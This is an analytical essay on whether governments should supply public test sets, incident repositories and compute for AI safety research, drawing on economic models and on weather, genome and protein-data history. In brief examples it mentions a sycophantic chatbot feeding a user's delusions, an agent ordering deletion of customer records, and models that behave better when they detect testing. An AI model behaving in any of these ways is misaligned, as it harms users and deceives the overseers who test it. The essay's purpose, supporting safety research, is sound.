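# Public data and computing as government support for AI safety research

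## What governments can supply and how it might help AI safety research

Governments often pay for things that a whole field of science can use, such as weather observations, genome sequences and time on supercomputers. Since 2022 some researchers have asked them to do the same for AI safety research, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. The field includes interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), robustness (getting a model to behave safely in unusual or hostile conditions), testing models for dangerous abilities, and alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend). For example, a chatbot is badly aligned if it encourages a distressed user's delusions because training rewarded it for agreeing with people.

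Much of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, was a frontier model in the spring of 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It noted the model's jump in hacking ability and reported that scientists broadly expected such skills to spread to other models, some of them with poor safeguards. It also stated that investment in more capable AI still outpaces work on safety, and called for more public and private money for safety research.

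The proposals cover public datasets for testing AI systems, collections of incident reports, and computing power. These resources differ in how close they are to being public goods. A public good, such as a storm warning on the radio, is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which it is hard to exclude anyone. A test that anyone can download comes close, but computing power does not. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts data and algorithms, which people can copy and share without loss, with chips, physical objects that an owner can lock away. *Future of Compute Review* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022) calls computing power "a finite, rivalrous resource". A government can therefore leave a dataset it publishes open to everyone, but it has to choose who gets time on a supercomputer it buys.

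### Three resources

A test set, or benchmark, is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. One popular test set measures how reliably models complete software tasks that take a professional anywhere from seconds to hours. A safety test set might instead contain several thousand requests for help with crimes, in a dozen languages, and measure how many the model refuses. University researchers would use public test sets to check whether a new safety method beats the old one. Government testers, such as those at the UK AI Security Institute, would use them to examine new models, and developers would use them to compare their products with rivals'. Casper and Mindermann see a need for safety tests that work across many languages and for better documentation, so that others can reproduce results.

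When a test is published, its questions and answers can end up in the internet text that developers use to train models. Researchers call this contamination, and it inflates a model's score because the model may have already seen the answers. A public body can hold some questions back and run the test itself, but then outsiders cannot check whether those questions are any good. Uncontaminated scores have limits too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

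An incident repository is an organised collection of reports of harm or failure. An entry might describe a chatbot that supported a vulnerable person's plan for self-harm, as has already happened. A good repository would also include near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did not. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) might issue a command to delete a company's customer records, which an engineer cancels in time. This is worth recording because the next company may have no engineer watching. Safety researchers would search the reports for failures that recur across models and build tests from them. Developers would check their own products for the same flaws, and regulators could judge where harm is growing.

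Bengio and colleagues found that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms remains limited for most risks. A government has an advantage over a university or a charity in collecting this data, because it can require companies to report it or promise them confidentiality if they do.

Compute is the processing power that people need to train, run or study AI models. Those who grant it usually measure it in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI work. Heim and Anderljung illustrated the scale with examples. BLOOM, a freely available language model from 2022, needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory to run, and a machine with enough memory cost over $199,000. The machine has eight graphics processors, so using it for a day takes 192 GPU-hours. Training costs far more. Google's PaLM, also from 2022, took more than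 64 days to train on thousands of chips, at a cloud price of $9 million to $23 million.

The main users of public compute for safety would be university groups and nonprofits without their own data centres. They could study how open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, produce their answers. They could also retrain such a model for harmful purposes, under controlled conditions, to see whether its safeguards survive. The case for government help rests partly on cost. In the twelve years to 2022, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, while the computing power each dollar spent on GPUs could buy doubled only every two and a half years. At those rates, the cost of keeping up with the leaders roughly tripled every year.

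Compute is also the resource most prone to capability spillover, where resources meant for safety research help make AI systems more powerful. A team given GPU-hours to study how models learn to deceive might discover and publish a more efficient way to train models in general.

### From a grant to a safer system

The policy relies on a chain of five links:

1. **Supply:** a government provides the resource.
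2. **Use:** safety researchers use it.
3. **Research:** they produce more or better research than they would have produced without it.
4. **Adoption:** developers adopt the results.
5. **Safety:** AI systems become safer.

A government might grant 20,000 GPU-hours on a planned supercomputer to a university team that works on "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge about pathogens, from a model before its release. Any one of five problems would be enough to cancel the benefit. The supercomputer may open two years late. The team may have nobody who can run jobs on it. A company may have been about to give the team the same hours, in which case the public money changes nothing. If the method works, developers may still ignore it because it delays their releases. If a developer does adopt it, attackers may retrain the knowledge back into the model.

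Casper and Mindermann express the most doubt about whether developers will adopt better methods. They think existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better ones will not be enough unless developers also face stronger incentives and accountability. They regard the science on sexual images of children as comparatively mature, and see the obstacles as standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can remove. More test sets or GPU-hours would do little for standardisation or adoption. Such resources could help more with problems that nobody yet has a working method for, such as models that recognise when they are being tested and behave better as a result.

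Testing the chain takes several kinds of evidence, because each kind can test only some of the links. The most persuasive evidence of cause and effect is often a natural experiment, in which a change affects some people or subjects and not others, so researchers can estimate its effect by comparing them. If a government opened a data archive to universities in one region a year before those in another, the difference in what the two groups published that year would be a fair estimate of the archive's effect.

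| Kind of evidence | Links it can test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Economic theory | Supply and research | Gives conditions for success, not measurements |
| Case histories from other sciences | Potentially all five | No view of what would have happened otherwise |
| Natural experiments | Use and research | Papers and citations are easier to count than safety |
| Programme records | Supply and use | Hours and grants are on file, results less often |
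| Surveys of researchers | Use | Respondents may gain by reporting a shortage |
| Record of shared test sets | Research and adoption | Scores can rise without safer behaviour |
| Incident reports | Adoption and safety | Counts depend on who bothers to report |
| Documented harms | Side effects at any link | Need weighing against benefits |

Most of the evidence on safety outcomes comes from fields other than AI. Assessing the whole chain from government support to safety means combining findings from different fields, which adds uncertainty beyond that in the findings themselves.

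### The 2022 submissions and what followed

The proposal took shape in Britain in 2022, when the government invited evidence for its Future of Compute Review. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2022), a group of five, two of whom worked at Anthropic, submitted *Future of compute review*. They asked for more compute for academics, especially those working on beneficial applications and on AI safety and security. They argued that companies had far more compute than universities, that whoever holds it shapes the field's incentives, and that wider access would let academics examine commercial research more closely. They also wanted the government to monitor how developers use compute, since it is easier to count than data, algorithms or talent.

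Heim and Anderljung sent the other submission in August 2022, on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford. They too wanted support for academic research and for outside scrutiny of powerful models, but questioned whether compute was the right form of support. Researchers given cash could choose among staff, data and computing, and might choose better than a central planner. But university purchasing rules can make computing hard to buy, and a national buyer can bargain for lower prices. They also proposed tiers of access, with stricter risk reviews for projects that want more compute.

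GovAI gave similar advice in the United States on the National AI Research Resource, a plan for shared computing and data. It suggested letting researchers spend their public compute budgets on existing large models through an API, an interface that passes requests to a model without handing over a copy. The National Science Foundation is still pursuing the plan's aim of wider access, with a new centre reported in September in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026).

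The British review panel reported in March 2023. According to the government's page, *Future of compute review* (2022), the panel advised setting a long-term direction, investing immediately in capacity, and supporting skills and international partnerships. It also proposed an AI Research Resource for Britain. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues welcomed that proposal but complained that the panel had given the new risks of compute-intensive AI only one short paragraph and made no practical recommendation about them.

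Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, puts the first stage of the AI Research Resource at £250 million, for machines in Cambridge and Bristol. In 2025 the government pledged more than £1 billion to expand it, aiming for a twentyfold increase by 2030. The programme is intended for users in academia, industry and the public sector, so it meets the 2022 request for academic compute more fully than the request for safety compute. Support specifically for safety comes through separate schemes such as the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK AI Security Institute.

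### Advocates and sceptics in 2026

Casper and Mindermann advocate the broadest range of government support. Besides research funding, they want shared reporting of serious incidents and secure facilities where outside testers can examine models. Their support depends on the condition about incentives, so they are sceptical of any plan that only supplies resources.

The British government funds public compute and also welcomes private donations of it. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years for safety research in Britain, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). Part of the capacity will go to testing AI agents. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AI's capabilities and safety must improve together, according to trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung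 in UK* (2026), and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the gift would help make future AI safe. Nvidia sells most of its chips to AI developers, so it has a conflict of interest in supporting research that might conclude those developers should slow down. But its offer raises the question of how much compute a government still needs to buy.

The older doubts still apply to the programmes of 2026, though none of the people who raised them opposes public support outright. Heim and Anderljung's doubt concerned the choice between giving researchers cash and giving them compute. Whittlestone and colleagues, in the 2023 reply, thought access to frontier models may be a more direct way to scrutinise them than a supercomputer, and wanted the AI Research Resource to offer both. Open-weight models have since partly weakened that objection. They now trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months,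 according to estimates cited by Casper and Mindermann, so a team with enough GPU-hours can study the inside of a fairly recent model without anyone's permission, but it still cannot do this with the closed models that most people use.

Sastry and colleagues think compute could be used to develop safety technologies before the riskier ones they guard against. One option they discuss is an international laboratory for understanding and controlling AI systems, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. They also insist that subsidised compute needs the same oversight as any other, because dangerous models can be trained on publicly funded chips as easily as on private ones.

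## Economic theory: when a shared resource speeds research

Economists have argued that markets supply too little research since at least 1959, when Richard Nelson wrote about basic science. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, attributed the shortage to the fact that research produces information. Research is risky, and a company that insured itself against failure would have less reason to succeed. The company also captures only part of the value of its discoveries, because rivals study its products and hire its staff. Once a discovery exists, sharing it costs almost nothing, so the best price for it is zero, but at that price nobody earns anything by making discoveries.

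Arrow gave the example of tests showing that a metal resists heat. Everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance benefits, and so does an inventor who goes on to test related metals, but no workable patent law would let the original researcher charge them all. He expected underinvestment to be worst in basic research, whose results mainly feed further research. Information is also hard to sell because buyers cannot judge it until they have seen it. A company offered a test set for deceptive behaviour would want to read the questions before paying, but would then have less need to buy them.

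Developers may also underinvest in safety research because much of the harm it prevents would fall on other people. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compared this to pollution, but noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking and that developers also have reputations to protect. The size of the shortage probably depends on the type of safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one company that supplies a language model and several that compete to sell products built on it. In this model, the supplier may invest too little in safety because it is not fully paid for the benefits, while the competing companies generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profits. A company that sells a customer-service chatbot has good reason to stop it insulting customers, but few customers will pay for a theory of why models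 deceive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likewise suggests that a shortage is likely in exploratory work, which has high upfront costs and also benefits competitors.

A shortage does not prove that governments should fill it. One alternative in the same work is to require AI companies to insure themselves through an insurer they jointly own, which would in effect make them pay for shared safety research. Arrow did want governments or other non-profit bodies to finance research, but saw no reliable way to calculate how much. He also cited a colleague's view that governments avoid risky projects and centralise too much.

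### Data can be a public good, but compute cannot

The undersupply argument applies almost directly to test sets. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes a well-designed test of frontier models as a public good that benefits regulators, customers and the public. Whoever pays for the test receives only a fraction of that value. Incident reports pose a similar problem, and a company that supplies one also suffers embarrassment while its competitors learn from the incident.

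Test sets become less useful, however, as their questions leak into training data or become too easy for better models. A government that wants a useful public test set has to keep paying for new versions.

Compute is an ordinary private good, and cloud companies already sell GPU-hours to anyone who can pay. A university that cannot afford them is short of money, which is not in itself a market failure. The argument for public compute has to rest on the research it supports. Safety research is undersupplied and compute is one of its inputs, so a government can get more research by paying for compute. But the same argument would justify paying for salaries or laboratory space.

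Supporters of compute grants therefore need a reason to prefer them to cash. One possible reason is that a small team cannot buy a twentieth of a large computing cluster. Arrow thought individual talent mattered more than the firm as an organisation, and that governments could contract with individual researchers if someone rented those researchers the equipment. Bulk discounts and awkward university purchasing rules, both of which GovAI described in 2022, are further reasons. All of these reasons depend on local circumstances, so a public supercomputer may make sense in one country and cash grants in another.

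### How much more research does compute buy?

How much a shared resource speeds research depends on what researchers are short of. Suppose research output equals compute^0.3 × labour^0.7, a standard form that economists call a Cobb–Douglas production function. Doubling compute would raise output by about 23% (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23), while doubling the number of researchers would raise it by about 62%. These exponents are illustrative, and natural experiments are the best source of real ones.

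The formula also assumes that compute can partly replace people, which is not always true. If three researchers can each design and interpret one experiment a week, and they already have enough compute to run three a week, doubling their compute does not speed up their research.

Economists describe the cases in between with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one ingredient can replace another. An elasticity of zero means one cannot replace the other, and an elasticity of one gives the formula above. The table shows how much output rises for a fixed number of researchers, starting from a balanced mix in which compute has a weight of 0.3.

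| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from doubling compute | Gain from 20 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (researchers are the bottleneck) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 40% |
| 1 (the formula above) | 23% | 146% |
| 2 | 26% | 317% |

The elasticity matters little when compute doubles, unless it is close to zero, but it matters a great deal for a twentyfold increase, which Britain plans for its AI Research Resource by 2030. At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited compute would raise output by only 43%.

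The best attempt to measure the elasticity in AI research produced two incompatible estimates. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means compute and researchers were good substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier models, which increases the compute needed for each realistic experiment, the estimate was about zero. They had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company used one-third as much compute for research as for training.

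Both results could be right for different kinds of safety research. Teams that study small open-weight models can run the same experiment more cheaply every year, while teams that need experiments near the frontier need more compute each year to keep up. Extra staff will not make up for a shortage of compute in frontier experiments.

Estimates for safety research rely on assumptions because hardly any measurements exist. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumed that half of a company's learning about safety needs no dedicated compute, for example because it comes from studying models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of compute. Under these assumptions, doubling safety compute raises learning by about a fifth. This is close to the 23% above, but neither figure comes from data on safety research.

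### When AI systems do the research

Compute can now supply some of the labour too, because AI systems carry out part of AI research and run on the same chips. If they could do all of it, doubling compute would double both inputs in the formula, and output would rise by 100% instead of 23%. An allowance to use commercial models through an API, which GovAI suggested in 2022, would now give researchers help with their work as well as models to study.

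How much extra compute can speed up research depends on which tasks AI still cannot do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as many tasks that must all be done, some of them only by people. If people must do a share h of the tasks, unlimited compute can raise output to at most (1/h)^2.56 times what the same people would produce without AI. (The exponent follows from the paper's assumption about how far plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another.) More compute brings a team closer to this limit, but the limit rises only when AI can do more of the tasks. It is about six times the human output when AI can do half the tasks, and about 62 times when AI can do 80% of them.

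A second limit is how well the work can be divided. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a team adds almost nothing by repeating another team's work. Some experiments must wait for the results of others, and copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots. Better tools for coordinating AI agents would ease the problem, but Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied its size.

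*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several inputs that could still hold AI research back, including human judgement, data and compute for experiments. A safety team with a thousand AI assistants may still have too few people who can tell which questions are promising. The value of public compute has therefore risen since 2022 mainly for teams that can direct such assistants.

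### Crowding out

Public supply can also replace private supply instead of adding to it, which economists call crowding out. Suppose a team has 100,000 GPU-hours a year, half of them donated by a company, and a government grants it another 100,000. If the company keeps donating, the team's compute doubles and the Cobb–Douglas formula gives 23% more research. If the company stops donating, half the grant in effect goes to the company, and the team ends up with 150,000 GPU-hours and only 13% more research.

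Crowding out is most likely when the public resource closely resembles a private one and private suppliers care more about the result than about providing it themselves. In safety research, this best describes work that already has commercial value. Developers test whether their chatbots refuse criminal requests because customers and courts expect it, so a public test set for English-language refusals might just save them money. Crowding out is least likely where private supply is close to zero, as with a confidential collection of near misses from competing companies.

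Private companies already supply some compute for safety research. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate, based on rough labels, that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. Grants to universities are unlikely to displace much of this, since the company needs safety work on its own unreleased models. Private donations to outside researchers are easier to displace. Such donations can also displace public spending. For example, a finance ministry might cut its safety compute budget because Nvidia has pledged $250 million.

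Governments can also crowd out other users by bidding for scarce chips. According to Gan, Anthropic has stated that demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity. During such a shortage, a large public purchase takes chips from other buyers until manufacturers produce more. The purchase achieves little if those buyers are other safety teams. If they are developers training more capable models, it also slows capability progress slightly, which matters if safety research needs to produce results before those models arrive.

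### A race between safety and capability

Suppose researchers need ten more years to learn how to make a dangerous AI capability safe, and developers are eight years from building it. Without help, safety arrives two years late. Now a government provides a shared resource that speeds up safety research by 30%. Some of the benefit spills over to capability research. (All the numbers here are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.)

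| Case | Safety ready | Capability arrives | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resource | 10 years | 8 years | 80% |
| Safety 30% faster, capability 2% faster | 7.7 years | 7.8 years | All |
| Safety 30% faster, capability 10% faster | 7.7 years | 7.3 years | 95% |

With 2% spillover safety wins by a few weeks, and with 10% it loses by five months. To find the general condition, let safety need S years and capability C years, and let the resource speed them up by fractions a and b. Safety then takes S / (1 + a) years and capability C / (1 + b). Safety comes first if:

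(1 + a) / (1 + b) > S / C

Here S / C is 1.25, so a resource with no spillover must speed up safety by more than 25%. One that speeds it up by 30% can have at most 4% spillover. The resource in the last row fails even though it helps safety three times as much as capability.

Delay makes the condition stricter. After three years without help, safety research would need seven more years and capability research five, and the required ratio would rise from 1.25 to 1.4. Even the resource with 2% spillover fails the condition if it arrives nine months late, which is a short delay for a supercomputer.

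### Is safety a fixed amount of work?

The model's least realistic assumption is that safety takes a fixed amount of work and has no value until that work is finished. Gan instead treats safety knowledge as a stock that grows, with each addition reducing the chance of catastrophe. On that view, the resource with 10% spillover is a success, because 95% of the work, instead of 80%, is done when the dangerous capability arrives. If the benefit depends only on how much work is done by then, the resource needs to speed up safety more than capability (a > b).

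Hendrycks and Mazeika give similar advice in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, and preferably to avoid advancing general capability at all, since safety research has sometimes done so. A resource that helps safety more than capability, but not by enough to close the gap, meets one of the two conditions and fails the other. Whether a government should fund such a resource depends on whether partial safety knowledge prevents disasters. For misuse it probably does, since a filter that stops most attempts to get help with a weapon is better than none. It might not for a system able to escape human control, since one remaining flaw might be enough to cause a disaster.

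Gan's results also suggest that the spillover from safety work to capability is most worth measuring. He looked for a fixed division of compute that would perform well under 13 assumptions about safety research. In his main case, not knowing which assumption was true added at most 0.15 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe if safety work did not advance capability. If it did, the added risk could reach 5.9 points. These figures come from a scenario with an assumed 75% risk, so their relative size is more informative than their absolute values.

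Some safety work may also be impossible to speed up. *A note about differential technological development*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical alignment problem that needs 1,000 person-years of research. Large teams can do 900 of them in parallel, but the other 100 consist of four strands that each take 25 years however many people help. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if all 900 person-years of parallel work get done in exchange. In the race above, a strand that takes 7.9 years regardless of funding would finish in time without the shared resource, but 2% spillover from the resource would make it late.

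The post's argument is strongest for theory, where one idea has to come before the next. One reader objected in the replies that researchers may need the results of parallel work to know which slow strands of research matter. The argument is also not a reason to reject a resource with negligible spillover, such as an incident repository that mainly records failures.

Other safety work cannot start until more capable models exist. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster development leaves less time to study the models at each level of capability. Suppose the last two years of safety work need a type of model that will appear only one year before a dangerous one. A 30% speed-up cuts that work to about eighteen months, which is still longer than the year available. Slower development would help, and earlier access to developers' unreleased models might too, but more GPU-hours alone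 would not.

The capability date may also change. If AI systems speed up their own development, an early spillover grows over time. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each one-point rise on a general index of AI capability would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimated the gain at 9% per point since coding agents appeared, with signs of an increase. Tadepalli found self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations.

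Developers may also change their behaviour when safety improves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that risk disaster whenever the leader's capability runs ahead of safety knowledge. Faster safety progress made it easier for both to hold back. But even when safety knowledge advanced almost as fast as the companies could advance capability, they could still race, each because the other was racing.

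Making compute cheaper for everyone can reduce safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers who divide their compute between performance and safety, where higher performance makes a system harder to keep safe. Suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, and each 1% rise in performance cuts safety by 1.5%. If developers then double both kinds of spending, the odds of avoiding disaster fall by 16%. If the cut is only 0.5%, the odds improve by 19%. A general subsidy is therefore risky, because its effect depends on how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. This is a reason to reserve public compute for safety research and to check what recipients do with it.

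## Case histories: weather data, the human genome and protein structures

Economic theory gives conditions under which a shared resource should speed up research. Case histories show how real programmes met those conditions, who paid, and who enforced the rules. Weather forecasting, genomics and the study of protein structures all gained a great deal from public data, but a data network for American cancer research cost at least $350 million and attracted few users.

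### Weather data

A forecast for Paris next week depends on today's weather over the Atlantic and the Arctic, so no country can forecast well using only its own measurements. National weather services have shared observations since the nineteenth century, and since 1950 they have done so through the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). Each country pays for its own stations, balloons and satellites, and receives everyone else's readings. The WMO conservatively estimates that the whole system costs about $10 billion a year.

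The international exchange of weather data almost collapsed in the 1990s. Several governments had told their weather services to behave more like businesses, and the services began to compete with one another and restrict their data. Zillman (2019), in *Origin, Impact and Aftermath of WMO Resolution 40*, recalls that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), of which he later became president, came close to a global "data war". Its 1995 congress gave the problem to a subgroup that negotiated late into the night for weeks. The delegates adopted the result, Resolution 40, on 21 June without objection.

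Under the resolution, members "shall" share essential data freely and without restriction, and "should" share additional data, to which they may attach conditions. WMO's *Annex I to Resolution 40 (Cg-XII)* sets the minimum they must share, which includes surface readings every six hours and, in general, enough data to describe the atmosphere at a scale of about 200 kilometres. The compromise let weather services keep selling more detailed products. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which 23 countries fund, charged its commercial licensees about €36,000 a year on average, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Drives Weather Data Demand Surge for Europe’s Top Forecaster* (2025).

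The WMO cannot fine a country that withholds readings, but the resolution works because a service that left the exchange would have to forecast from only its own data. A broader policy has since replaced the resolution. Digital Watch's *World Meteorological Organization* reports that the new policy covers 193 countries and territories and reaffirms free exchange. Many readings are still not collected or not shared. WMO's *New study shows socio-economic benefits of weather observations* (2021) cites a World Bank estimate that fixing this for surface observations would be worth more than $5 billion a year.

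The shared observations later turned out to have a use that nobody had planned. Old weather records have gaps, and forecasters kept changing the models they used to fill them. In a reanalysis, scientists run one modern weather model through decades of past observations. The model forecasts the next few hours, software corrects the forecast towards the observations, and the cycle repeats. For a single temperature, the standard correction is:

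corrected value = forecast + K × (observation − forecast)

K is the forecast's error variance divided by the sum of the forecast's and the observation's error variances. Suppose the forecast is 12°C, the thermometer reads 14°C, and the forecast's error variance is three times the thermometer's. K is then 0.75, and the corrected value is 13.5°C. A real reanalysis also accounts for how errors are correlated across places and variables, so a reading from one ship improves the estimate for the surrounding ocean where there are no readings.

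ECMWF's first full reanalysis, in 1995, covered 15 years. Its fifth, ERA5, came out in 2019 and describes the atmosphere hour by hour since 1940, on a grid of about 31 kilometres. The European Union's climate service provides it free. *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, by Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, cites a 2024 study that put ERA5's value to society above €1 billion a year.

Scientists built ERA5 to study the climate, but it also suits machine learning. A developer gives a model the state of the atmosphere at one moment, has it predict the state six hours later, and adjusts the model according to the error. Forty years of data provide about 58,000 such examples. *Introducing the Anemoi training-ready version of ERA5* (Chantry, Buontempo and Raoult, 2025) lists several early models trained entirely on ERA5, including Nvidia's FourCastNet, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast.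 *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compares ten AI weather models, all trained mainly on ERA5.

Without ERA5, developers would probably have used an American or Japanese reanalysis, so most of the credit belongs to public reanalysis in general. Agencies in both countries had produced reanalyses before ERA5, according to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026). *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes six AI models from national and international weather centres, and the German weather service trained one of the six on an archive other than ERA5.

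AI models now beat the best physics-based forecasts on many measures. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues tested forecasts of temperature over land in 2022 in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026). Three days ahead, the error of Google DeepMind's WeatherNext2 was 25% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were hotter than any forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext2. Statistical correction, which most weather services apply anyway, cut the physics-based ensemble's error by 14% and reduced its share of missed records to the AI level.

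Earlier studies had found AI models worse at predicting record-breaking weather. Wessel and colleagues attribute this to the studies' use of AI models that give a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme. Their own test covers only heat in one year. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found that all the AI models they tested lost some of the variation in wind at scales below about 2,000 kilometres when forecasting ten days ahead. Most AI models also need a physics-based system to estimate the weather at the start of the forecast, although ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a new model that works directly from observations.

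Public data can make it harder to judge the models trained on it. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses ERA5 as the true answer, which may favour models trained on ERA5, so it also checks the results against a second record. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues avoided contamination by testing on data from 2024, because many models had been trained on data up to 2022. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) applies the same idea to climate models, which are trained on data from 1979 to 2014 and tested on the following ten years. Weather scientists can get new test data by waiting, but AI safety researchers have to write new test questions themselves.

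### The human genome

In the Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, laboratories in six countries worked out the sequence of human DNA, which is about three billion chemical letters long. The American government spent about $2.7 billion on the project, in 1991 dollars. Sequencing machines could read only short pieces of DNA, which software assembled into longer ones. In early 1996 about 99% of the sequencing remained, and two laboratories could easily spend months on the same stretch.

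*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces how the Human Genome Project handled data sharing. A 1992 rule gave American grant holders six months to share their data. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda and agreed to much stricter terms. Large centres would automatically put every assembled piece of DNA longer than 1,000 letters online, preferably each day, and send finished sequences to public databases at once. John Sulston and Robert Waterston brought the idea from their work on the worm *C. elegans*, whose researchers had long shared unpublished maps to catch errors and avoid duplication.

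The Bermuda Principles were also meant to discourage patents. Companies were trying to patent gene fragments without knowing what the genes did, and a fragment that is already public is not new enough to patent. The drug company Merck, which had the same concern, paid Waterston's laboratory to publish gene fragments within 48 hours, and about 163,000 were public by August 1995. Arrow's theory predicts that companies will supply too little of this kind of information, but a company may still pay for it if letting a rival control it would cost more.

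Some leading geneticists objected to daily release. Maynard Olson, who supported open data, thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was working. Craig Venter and Mark Adams argued in *Science* that researchers should be cautious about releasing unreviewed results. Sulston responded by keeping two grades of data. The daily release was a preliminary version that people could use at their own risk, while finished sequence had to reach 99.99% accuracy, or at most one error in 10,000 letters.

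The meeting had no legal power, so enforcement depended mostly on two funders. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the human sequencing, and in 1996 both made rapid release a condition of their grants. The NIH could not ban patents under American law, but it advised against patents on raw sequence and said it would watch for them. From 1997 a laboratory could reserve only about three times as much DNA as it had released the year before, so laboratories that held data back lost regions of the genome to others that released theirs.

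Countries that funded their own laboratories came under pressure too. The German research ministry had promised a group of eight companies three months of privileged access to data. In March 1997 two American officials wrote that, with such restrictions, Germany was not in fact taking part in the project. The head of the German sequencing consortium threatened to refuse a grant worth about $12 million unless he could publish immediately. The ministry exempted the sequencing laboratories by early 1998, and later it could not trace any patent to the privileged access. Japan received a similar letter in 1998, and its laboratories complied without a written rule.

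Many laboratories did not achieve daily release, and in 1997 some still released data only every three months. Maxson Jones and colleagues consider rapid sharing before publication a more important result than daily release. One geneticist recalled that virtually every cell biologist he knew began the morning by checking the latest entries. His recollection is good evidence that biologists used the data, but weak evidence of how much faster biology advanced as a result. The restrictions that the company Celera placed on its own gene data offer a better comparison for estimating that effect.

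AI safety funders would struggle to enforce conditions in the same way. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust could exclude a laboratory from the Human Genome Project because they paid for nearly all of it. AI developers pay for their own research, so grant conditions would not bind those that don't need grants.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what it does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years and, by a common estimate, costs about $100,000. American crystallographers, who infer the shapes from the way crystals scatter X-rays, set up the Protein Data Bank at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. It opened in 1971 with seven structures and passed 200,000 in 2023. At $100,000 each, replacing them would cost about $20 billion.

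Deposits were voluntary at first, and many scientists published a structure but withheld the coordinates of its atoms. In 1989 the International Union of Crystallography recommended depositing coordinates on publication, though authors could delay their release for a year. Journals gradually made deposit compulsory, and by the end of the 1990s *Nature* and *Science* required release when the article appeared. This was easy to enforce, because editors only had to ask for the deposit number and few scientists would give up a paper in *Nature* to keep their coordinates private. Journals have less influence over AI safety research, much of which appears on company websites and preprint servers.

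Researchers also needed a way to test whether anyone could predict a protein's structure from its amino-acid sequence alone. Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has done this every two years. Its organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they are about to solve, or have just solved but not published. Contestants receive only the sequences and have a few weeks to submit predictions. Assessors then compare these with the laboratory structures without knowing who made each prediction. Contamination is hardly possible because the structures are not yet public. The contest does not pay for any of the experiments.

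The main score, GDT, is an average of four percentages. Assessors lay the prediction over the real structure and count the amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre):

GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

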